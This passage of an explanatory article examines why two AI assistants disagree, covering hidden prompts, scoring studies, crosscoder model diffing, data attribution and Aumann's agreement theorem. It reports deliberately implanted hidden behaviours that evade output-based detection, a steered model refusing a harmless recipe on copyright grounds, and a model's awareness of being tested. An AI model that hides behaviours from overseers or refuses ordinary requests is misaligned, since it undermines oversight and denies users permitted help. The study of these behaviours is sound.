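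Deleting text also shortens the context, and in the study by Jain and colleagues even unrelated text affected some models. Someone with API access can control for this by replacing a note with neutral text of the same length. They can also give each assistant the other's instructions and, as a control, reword B's own instructions without changing their meaning. If A's instructions change B's answer no more than the rewording does, they probably aren't the cause of the disagreement.

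### What an outsider cannot see

The developer's system prompt stays in place when a user switches off memory and custom instructions. Outsiders can read some of these prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of users' views on system prompts, showed participants real examples from Anthropic and xAI. But outsiders usually can't confirm which version was in force when an assistant gave a particular answer.

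Memory is harder to inspect. OpenAI lets users ask what ChatGPT remembers and delete saved notes, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu report that its help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects details from past chats or combines them. In their own attempts, what ChatGPT saved was unpredictable. It saved nothing after they had repeated a persona's opinions up to ten times. It saved one persona's support for diversity programmes after a single message, but the other's opposition only after 20 messages and a direct command to remember it.

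Using an API doesn't solve this problem because, as Jain and colleagues point out, it doesn't include the commercial products' memory features. A researcher can paste in an imitation of the notes but can't reproduce how the product chose them. If A and B still disagree on their websites with every visible setting switched off, but agree through their APIs under identical instructions, the hidden system prompts are a likely cause. Other differences between the websites and the APIs could also be responsible, and determining the cause requires the providers' logs.

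## Do models still disagree when given identical material?

Suppose the pharmacist sends the withdrawal notice to both models through their APIs, with the same instructions and no search, and they still disagree. Differences in documents or other context can't explain the disagreement. Either the models learned different things in training, or the question has more than one reasonable answer, or the answers vary by chance.

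Researchers who use models to turn text into data create this situation on a large scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from seven developers the question-and-answer parts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives of large American companies discuss their results with analysts. The models received identical prompts, had no search access and ran at temperature 0. They scored each call on thirteen measures, such as how positive the managers sounded, how clearly they answered and how much political risk they mentioned.

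The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, where 1 means that both ranked the calls in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Agreement depended heavily on the measure, with a correlation of 0.85 for positive or negative tone but only 0.32 for how much the managers emphasised integrity.

### The three parts of a score

Two models can disagree because one always scores higher, or because they react differently to particular calls. These invented scores, for how uncertain the managers sounded, contain both patterns:

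| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call 1** | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Call 2** | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Call 3** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The calls average 6, 5 and 4, so the models together rate Call 1 as the most uncertain. This part of the variation comes from the transcripts. The models also average 6, 5 and 4, because A tends to score high and C low, and this part is the stable difference between providers. From these two patterns we would expect A to give Call 3 a score of 5, which is the overall average of 5, minus 1 for the call, plus 1 for the model. A gave it 6, and the extra point is specific to this combination of provider and transcript. The squared distances of the nine scores from the overall average add up to 18, and each of the three parts accounts for 6.

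The real scores split almost as evenly. On average, the transcript accounted for 34.4% of the variance, stable differences between providers for 33.4%, and provider-by-transcript differences for 32.2%. (Unlike the example, the study also corrects for the part of the provider-by-transcript differences that ends up in the averages.) The transcript accounted for 74% of the variance in tone scores but only 21% in uncertainty scores, where stable differences between providers accounted for 62%.

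If one model consistently scores higher than another, an overseer can remove the difference by subtracting each model's average from its scores. No such correction removes the provider-by-transcript part of the disagreement, which also includes some chance variation because each model scored each call only once. The rank correlation of 0.52 isn't affected by consistent differences, since adding a point to all of a model's scores doesn't change their order, so the disagreement isn't only due to some models scoring more strictly than others. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models reported relatively high confidence, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

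### Why an exact rule didn't help

One of the thirteen measures was specificity, or how much concrete information the managers gave. When the models judged this as a whole, their average correlation was 0.54. When they were told to use an explicit rule instead, counting names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, then dividing by the number of words, the correlation was 0.23, the lowest of all thirteen measures.

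The models applied the rule badly. OpenAI's model counted a median of 12 specific items and Google's counted 100, while the models' estimates of the total word count ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Using the true word counts raised the correlation to 0.47, still no better than the general judgement.

Some disagreements over meaning may have had the same cause. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75. Qwen gave it 0, even though its explanation mentioned the tariffs. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the models had different implicit definitions of political risk. But the prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk, so it seems more likely that Qwen failed to apply the definition it had.

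The Qwen model had only seven billion parameters, and the others included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old and small for 2026. In September 2026 the researchers rescored 250 calls on three measures with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the counting rule and from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity, and stayed at about 0.9 for tone. The better models disagreed less, mostly on the counting rule, where the old ones had been miscounting.

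### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models can get the same score on a test while getting different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Pairs of leading models (those with more than 60% accuracy) disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17% to 32%.

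Yang and Wang rule out random noise because the models always chose the most likely token, but that setting also hides cases where two tokens were almost equally likely. Disagreement rates must shrink as models improve, because two models can only disagree on a question if at least one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of questions.

Even a few errors can change a conclusion if they fall mainly in one group. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which software read patients' notes and recorded side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0. Software with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two programs with higher accuracy, about 94%, produced estimates further from the true effect. One missed side effects mainly in treated patients and produced 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in untreated patients and produced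 1.43.

Reanalyses of real studies found similar problems. In a trial of a literacy programme, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing, while scores from eight models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. A study of Russian state television had found that it linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. When labels from the same eight models replaced the human labels, two models' labels reversed the result. Gemma-3-27B, one of those two, labelled half of the news items differently from GPT-OSS-120B, whose labels supported the original finding.

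### Is it the question or the model?

Whether a news item credits an official is often debatable, so people might disagree about the same items as models do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts. The researchers followed the same written rules as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two models drawn at random (possibly the same one twice) gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% when they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%.

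The researchers then rewrote the rules for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Their agreement with each other rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. The researchers had read the texts before, which may have helped them agree, but the models had no such advantage. Two small models did worse with the longer rules. This fits the failure of the counting rule, since a clearer rule helps only a model that can follow it.

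Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute more of the disagreement to the models. They found that when models disagreed about a call, analysts and investors did not later disagree more than usual, so the text was probably not ambiguous. This is a weak test, because analysts forecast earnings rather than score how clearly a manager spoke. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison is more informative because people and models answered the same question about the same text.

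But ambiguity can't explain all of the disagreement, because models sometimes disagreed even when all three researchers agreed. It also doesn't explain why one model consistently chooses the same label for texts that could receive either. If the models had labelled the unclear Russian news items at random, the estimated effect would have shrunk towards zero. For the effect to reverse, a model's labels must have differed from the human ones in one way for good news and in another for bad news.

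An overseer can test the question by adding the missing rule and asking again. The pharmacist might write, "Count the tablet as withdrawn only if pharmacies must stop selling every batch." If A and B now agree, the original question was ambiguous. The pharmacist can also ask a few colleagues separately to answer the original question using the notice, and see whether they disagree too.

The overseer can test the models on cases where colleagues are unanimous, running each model several times on each case. A disagreement that persists across the repeated runs probably comes from the models. If A and B also disagree about 20 borderline notices, and A's answer is yes on 18 of them, A leans more toward yes than B does. If neither model leaned more toward yes, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 2,500 sets of 20 disagreements.

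### What the models learned differently

An overseer doesn't need to look inside the models to find out what kind of difference separates them. A few closed-book questions, asked with search and memory off, can show it:

| Difference | Question |
|---|---|
| **Facts remembered** | Which tablet has this licence number? |
| **Training cutoff** | As of June this year, which blood-pressure tablets had the regulator withdrawn since January? |
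| **Threshold** | A company has recalled 10 of a tablet's 40 batches. Has the tablet been withdrawn, yes or no? |
| **Values** | A tablet has a small, unproven risk of contamination, and a substitute would take three days to arrive. Should a pharmacist keep dispensing it? |

The last two questions include all the necessary facts, so a difference in what the models remember shouldn't affect the answers.

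Two models can recall different answers that both come from real sources. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 closed-book questions for which published sources give conflicting answers. For example, sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model recalled both answers for only 52.4% of the questions, although it almost always recalled at least one. Taking the best response to each question from any model raised this to 81.2%, so different models had complete answers to different questions.

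Models recalled both answers more often when more pages in a sample of the web supported the less common one. Pan and colleagues didn't know what was in each model's training data, so this is only indirect evidence that exposure in training explains the difference. An overseer should ask each model whether other answers exist before concluding that the model doesn't know them.

**Training cutoff.** A model can't have learned in training about events that happened after its developer finished collecting the data. *Re-Search* (2026) lists cutoffs for six models, ranging from June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B to August 2025 for GPT-5.4. These dates are only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events a few months after its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok-4 gave its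 cutoff as November 2023, but its answers about dated events pointed to late 2024, which matched its developer's statement. The pharmacist can therefore estimate each model's cutoff by asking about withdrawals from several months and seeing where its knowledge stops.

The date in the question matters because a model can know about a change and still give the old answer. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 knew about the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers when the question had no date. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this to as much as 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt was much less reliable. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the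 old province at least 68% of the time. An outdated answer to an undated question is therefore weak evidence of an early training cutoff.

Differences in cutoff matter much less when the text contains the answer. In the earnings-call study, the gap between two models' cutoffs had a correlation of 0.00 with how much they agreed.

The pharmacist can find each system's threshold by repeating the question with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 recalled batches. If A switches to "yes" at 10 and B only at 40, they have the same facts but use the word "withdrawn" differently, much as Gemini and Sonar used the middle labels differently in Lenz's study.

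Models from the same developer can still apply different safety thresholds. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples. Disagreement may still be greater between developers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied substantially more between models from different providers than between models from the same one, and that telling a model to imitate particular experts changed its labels relatively little.

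A model may also be strict about one thing and lenient about another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour and asked whether 5,000 responses followed them. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Claude objected to a science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request, while o3 accepted it. But Claude accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer. The pharmacist should therefore measure each model's threshold with questions about medicines, not with a general test of strictness.

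**Values.** Two models can agree on the facts and on what the words mean but recommend different actions because they weigh safety, convenience or the user's wishes differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wanted a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs. A model had to choose between doing the task as asked and protecting the business from a bad decision.

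Twelve models diverged widely on more than 70,000 of these requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so the total is weak evidence of how often models disagree over values in ordinary use. They also used Claude 4 Opus to identify the values in each response, which may have skewed the comparison.

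To check whether values explain a disagreement about the tablet, the pharmacist can change only the stakes, such as how long patients would wait for a substitute. Suppose A recommends stopping dispensing when the wait would be three days, and B recommends continuing. If both recommend stopping when a substitute is already on the shelf, and continuing when the wait would be a month, the models probably differ in how they weigh possible contamination against a missed dose.

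## Can a learned difference be located inside the models or in their training data?

Questions about facts, thresholds and values can only uncover differences that an overseer has thought to ask about. Model diffing looks for systematic differences between two models without specifying them in advance, by comparing either the models' outputs or the numbers they compute internally. It might show, for example, that B gives less weight to official notices than A does. Other methods start from a single answer and look for the training documents that led to it.

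### Features as directions

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the list has 2,880 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. Because models represent more concepts than the list has numbers, the patterns overlap, and researchers cannot identify them just by looking at the numbers.

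A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, known as features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength at this token. Almost all the strengths are zero. For the word "withdrawn" in the regulator's notice, the active features might include one for medicines and one for official announcements. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

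### One dictionary for two models

Separate dictionaries for A and B would be hard to compare. Feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other, and the activations might not even have the same length. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a network that describes both models with one shared set of features. Current versions of this crosscoder work as follows:

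1. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder takes one activation from each.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a score for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two models' scores.
3. It keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each model also has its own decoder, which holds one direction per feature. Both decoders receive the same scores. One rebuilds A's activation from them, and the other rebuilds B's.

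Training adjusts the encoders and decoders until both reconstructions are as accurate as possible. A feature that matters in both models needs a substantial direction in both decoders. If it matters only in A, then B's decoder has no use for it. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R = length of A's direction / (length of A's direction + length of B's direction)

If A's direction has a length of 1.8 and B's has a length of 0.2, R is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to A. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally important in both, and 1 means that only A has it. (When one model has longer activations than the other, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each length by the square root of the number of values in that model's activation.)

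Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic made it from. The features' relative norms in the two models fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, but most of these had no obvious meaning.

### Why ordinary crosscoders miss and mislabel differences

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why crosscoders favour shared features. Suppose that adding a feature improves the reconstruction of one model by 3 units and incurs a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. A feature that does the same for both models has a net gain of 4. Real models contain far more concepts than a crosscoder has room for, so training fills most of the space with shared features. An exclusive feature has to improve reconstruction a lot to be included,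 and it often does so by combining unrelated concepts. In the paper's comparison of two Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

A crosscoder can also label a feature as exclusive to one model when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the original training penalty, which grows with the length of a feature's two directions. If a concept is weaker in B than in A, the penalty can shrink B's direction to zero and leave part of B's activation unexplained. The crosscoder can also rebuild the concept in B from a combination of other features. In both cases, the concept wrongly appears to be missing from B.

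To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took a supposedly exclusive feature and calculated how much of it would best help explain the other model's activations. They divided this by the same figure for the model it was supposed to be exclusive to. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original method labelled 3,176 features exclusive to the chat version, but many of them failed this check.

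A version called BatchTopK largely solved the problem. Instead of penalising length, it keeps only the strongest features, with the average number kept fixed across a batch of text. Its chat-only features showed almost none of these errors, and they included recognisable ones for false information and for several reasons to refuse a request. BatchTopK made the exclusive label more reliable, but training still favours shared features because it rewards a feature for helping to rebuild both models.

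### Reserving space for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed that preference by dividing the dictionary in advance. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 features:

| Part of the dictionary | Share | Features |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama only** | 5% | 6,554 |
| **Qwen only** | 5% | 6,554 |
| **Shared** | 90% | 117,964 |

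The crosscoder can't use a Llama-only feature to rebuild Qwen's activations, so training no longer pushes the feature to be useful in both models.

The training data was 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The two models sometimes divide text into different tokens. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of identical text and paired the two models' activations at the end of each stretch, which worked for more than 99% of a sample of texts. Claude Opus 4.1 then described each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most and flagged features that might relate to harm, bias or censorship.

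Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models found only one version of the CCP feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

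A description based on ten passages doesn't prove that a feature affects what the model writes. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model is answering:

new activation = old activation + α × s × d

Here d is the feature's direction, s is its greatest strength in the training data, and α sets how strongly to steer, with negative values suppressing the feature. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the CCP feature made it produce something like propaganda, while suppressing the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Strengthening the American exceptionalism feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into an assertion of American superiority, though suppressing it had no clear effect. Claude rated the answers to 30 prompts for each feature. Both features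 had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other.

The researchers ran Qwen's weights directly, outside any official app, so its refusals come at least partly from training, as DeepSeek R1's did.

### More real differences, and more false ones

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also built an artificial pair of models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model or the other. The divided dictionary recovered more of those 102 than the ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and some of which matched no concept. This is predictable, because the crosscoder reserves 13,108 places for exclusive features whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

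To test independently whether features in the real models were exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate mathematical map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude then scored how much the effects differed, from 1 (the same) to 5 (completely different). The political features all scored 5.

But a score of 5 could also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature made the model describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user", which counted as a completely different effect, so the feature got the highest score for exclusivity. This is weak evidence that Qwen lacks the concept of a floating island. Even a valid score of 5 shows only that Qwen has no matching direction, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge. Similarly,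 Llama can contain information about the CCP's positions without having Qwen's feature for expressing them.

Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results depended partly on chance. Across five crosscoders trained with different random starts or partition sizes, the broad CCP feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, but the narrower Chinese features appeared only two or three times. An overseer who trains one crosscoder and finds nothing relevant may therefore have missed a relevant feature by chance. The crosscoder's dictionary explained only about 82% of the variation in the activations, so the cause of a disagreement could also lie in the rest.

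The method can still find differences that nobody was looking for. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they discovered a feature that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. (The DeepSeek model also had a CCP feature. This isn't independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.)

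Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a model that uses only part of its network for each token with one that uses all of it. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variation, but the paper leaves interpreting the features to future work.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders, including the one with reserved features, miss the small changes that further training on a narrow subject makes to a model. Their crosscoder also learns to predict the difference between the original and retrained models' activations, which gives small changes more weight. They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours, such as belief in a false fact, and found features that controlled those behaviours. The method did no better than simpler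 ones that compare activations without a dictionary.

### Comparing only the outputs

Output-based diffing doesn't need access to either model's activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "A uses more tables". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

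frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the hypothesis names the right model / prompts where the behaviour appears

The two measures can differ widely. One test model had received extra training on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%).

Kempf and colleagues compared this simple method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. The two methods' hypotheses scored about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the simple method's descriptions were more general. For example, when a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the simple method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7%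 to 13.9%.

The autoencoder in the comparison analysed a third model's activations as that model processed the answers of the models under study. Both methods therefore depended entirely on those answers, not on the activations of the models that wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show that a simple method can replace a crosscoder.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about this use of autoencoders. In their tests, autoencoders found larger differences than language-model methods, which cost two to eight times as much. Part of the conflict may come from how they measured success. They subtracted how often a behaviour appeared in the other models' answers from how often it appeared in one model's answers. A behaviour therefore scores 10 points whether it appears in 10% of A's answers and none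 of B's, or in 55% of A's and 45% of B's. Kempf and colleagues separated frequency from accuracy for this reason, and they also improved the language-model method.

A general habit can look like a disagreement about facts. Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. One prompt described eggs going into and out of a carton, then asked how many had "left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket and answered several possible versions of the question. A model without this habit might give only a number.

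Output-based methods can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, because few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. More relevant prompts might also have helped. Similarly, a general sample of chatbot conversations may contain no questions about recalls or licences.

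### Tracing an answer to training data

Training data attribution is the counterpart of context attribution for the documents that shaped the weights. An influence score estimates how much a particular answer would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. A common form is:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

The gradient, g, describes how small changes to each weight would affect the model's error on a text. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the error curves as the weights change. The score is high if the weight changes that reduce the model's error on the document also make the answer more likely. For example, if a model has only two weights and the answer's gradient is (1, 1), then, ignoring H, a document with the gradient (2, 1) scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. A document with the gradient (1, −1) scores 0, because its effects on the answer cancel out.

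The direct way to test whether certain documents led a model to its answer is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that doing this one document at a time takes too much computation for large models, and that even approximate versions require hundreds of retrainings. Researchers therefore often train small models on known facts and check whether a method for tracing answers to training documents ranks the documents containing a fact above the rest.

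Plain text search is hard to beat on such tests. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and ignores the model. Jiao and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks were too easy for it because the supporting documents repeated the words of the question and answer. They replaced names in the documents, for example Microsoft with Google, to reduce the overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while the best gradient-based method placed 63%. But comparing the model's internal activations for the two texts also placed 63%, and no method was best across all of the benchmark's tasks.

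In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. BM25 performed well throughout because each function had a unique name. The gradient methods did worse, especially when many documents stated the same fact. TRAK, one of these methods, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50.

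Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to two design choices. The usual methods average over every word in a document, although only a few words state the fact, and they give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the key word a probability of 99%, the usual gradient for that word is one hundredth (1 − 0.99) of what it would be with log-odds. Using log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

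In the retraining test on a separate benchmark, removing the documents that the strongest existing method ranked highest reduced the model's factual accuracy by 30%. With both changes, accuracy fell by 46%. So the improved scores identify documents that affect accuracy, at least for short facts in small models.

An overseer with access to the training data should probably start with a text search for the tablet's name and licence number, which are as distinctive as the invented functions. The search would show whether the withdrawal notice was in A's training data but not in B's. Influence scores for B's answer couldn't show that the notice was missing, because they only rank documents that are in the training data. But a text search can't establish that the notice caused A's answer, and it would be a poor way to find the source of a habit that no particular words express, such as a tendency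 to pass doubtful claims.

### From an average difference to one answer

Model diffing lists ways in which two models tend to differ, but the pharmacist wants to know why they disagreed about one tablet. A feature on the list explains that disagreement only if changing the feature changes a model's answer about the tablet.

Suppose A recommends that pharmacists stop dispensing the tablet and B recommends that they continue. A crosscoder has found an exclusive feature in A that responds to safety warnings. The overseer can subtract the feature's contribution from A's activations, ask the same question ten times, and then do the same with an unrelated feature of similar strength as a control. These results are invented:

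| Model A | "Stop dispensing" answers |
|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 9 |
| **Without the safety-warning feature** | 2 |
| **Without an unrelated feature** | 9 |

A's answer depended on the safety-warning feature. If A had still said "stop" nine times without it, the feature might be a real difference between the models but would not explain this disagreement. The control matters because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. At high steering strengths, Llama's and Qwen's answers often broke down into repetition, and an overseer could mistake this for a change of verdict.

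Strengthening a feature is a weaker test than removing it. If strengthening a feature enough makes B say "stop", the feature can produce that answer, but A may have reached it some other way. The Tiananmen example is more persuasive because suppressing the CCP feature changed an answer that Qwen gave without any steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the feature came from deliberate training or was a side effect of the data. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that researchers haven't yet established whether such features reflect real differences in how two models process information.

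### What each method needs

| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| **Output-based diffing** | Answers from both models to the same prompts |
| **Crosscoder** | The weights of both models |
| **Steering or removing a feature** | The weights of the model being changed |
| **Influence scores** | The model's weights and its training data |
| **Text search for a source** | The training data |

Comparing small models with a crosscoder takes a modest amount of computing. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three chips to collect the activations and another day on one chip to train each crosscoder, plus about half a million requests to Claude to describe the features. Access to the models and their training data is usually the greater obstacle. A developer can compare its own models, and Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested developed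 during training. Other methods compare two versions of one model and separate the effects of new data from those of changed weights, but they require both versions and their training datasets, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research.

Training a crosscoder on closed models from two rival companies requires the weights of both, and the pharmacist has neither set. The remaining option is to ask both assistants a few hundred questions about recalls, have a third model describe how the answers differ, and check whether those descriptions hold on new questions.

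## Does the disagreement end when the systems share their evidence?

The pharmacist can't compare the two models' weights, but can show each assistant everything the other found. This should end the disagreement if A and B disagree only because they read different documents. If they learned different things in training, some of the disagreement should remain, and in a simple case we can calculate how much.

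### What pooling should do

Suppose that reports about the tablet are right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A has seen one report that the regulator withdrew the tablet, and B has seen two reports that the regulator did not withdraw it.

The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A "yes" report is four times as likely if the regulator withdrew the tablet as if it didn't (0.8 / 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4, and a "no" report divides them by 4. The odds before any reports are the prior odds.

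If both assistants start from even odds, A arrives at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and B at 1 to 16, about 0.06. When they pool the three reports, both arrive at 1 to 4, or 0.2. Averaging their original probabilities would instead give 0.43.

Now suppose B learned in training that regulators rarely withdraw tablets, and starts from odds of 1 to 9:

| | Prior odds | Own reports only | All three reports |
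|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **B with even prior odds** | 1 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| **B with sceptical prior odds** | 1 to 9 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

With all three reports, A's odds are 1 to 4 and the sceptical B's are 1 to 36. A's odds are nine times B's, the same ratio as their prior odds. More shared reports won't change that ratio, because each one multiplies both assistants' odds by the same number. Sharing evidence therefore removes only the part of a disagreement that came from the evidence, and the rest came from the priors.

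The remaining disagreement can be hard to see, though. After five more "yes" reports, A would be at 0.996 and B at 0.97, and an overseer who asked only for a yes or no would think the assistants had the same priors.

The diagnosis also depends on both assistants reading the evidence the same way. If B started from even odds but treated reports as right only 60% of the time, it would end at 0.4 while A ended at 0.2. The pharmacist can check whether the priors differ by asking each assistant for a probability without any documents. If the two probabilities match, the gap comes from how the assistants read the reports.

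A sceptical prior can be justified. If regulators do withdraw about one such tablet in ten, B's starting point is better than A's. B can't share the thousands of pages it learned this from, but the pharmacist can look up the withdrawal rate.

### Agreement without showing the evidence

In theory, A and B can end their disagreement without even showing each other their reports. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people can reach it by telling each other their probabilities, if they trust each other. Both must also be ideal Bayesians, who update their probabilities exactly as probability theory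 requires.

The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. A's private information divides them into groups, and A must give the event the same probability, q, in every group, because otherwise A's probability wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability across all the groups together is therefore also q. By the same argument, B's probability must equal the event's probability across these same situations, so it is q too.

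It isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Aumann's example has four equally likely cases, which we can adapt to the tablet. The regulator has withdrawn it in cases 1 and 4 but not in 2 and 3. A knows only whether the truth is in the first two cases or the last two. B knows only whether it is case 4. If the truth is case 1, A's probability is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But B can't be sure that A knows B's figure, because in case 3 A couldn't rule out case 4, where B would be certain. Now let them talk:

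1. A says 1/2. B learns nothing, since A would say this in all four cases.
2. B says 1/3, which rules out case 4.
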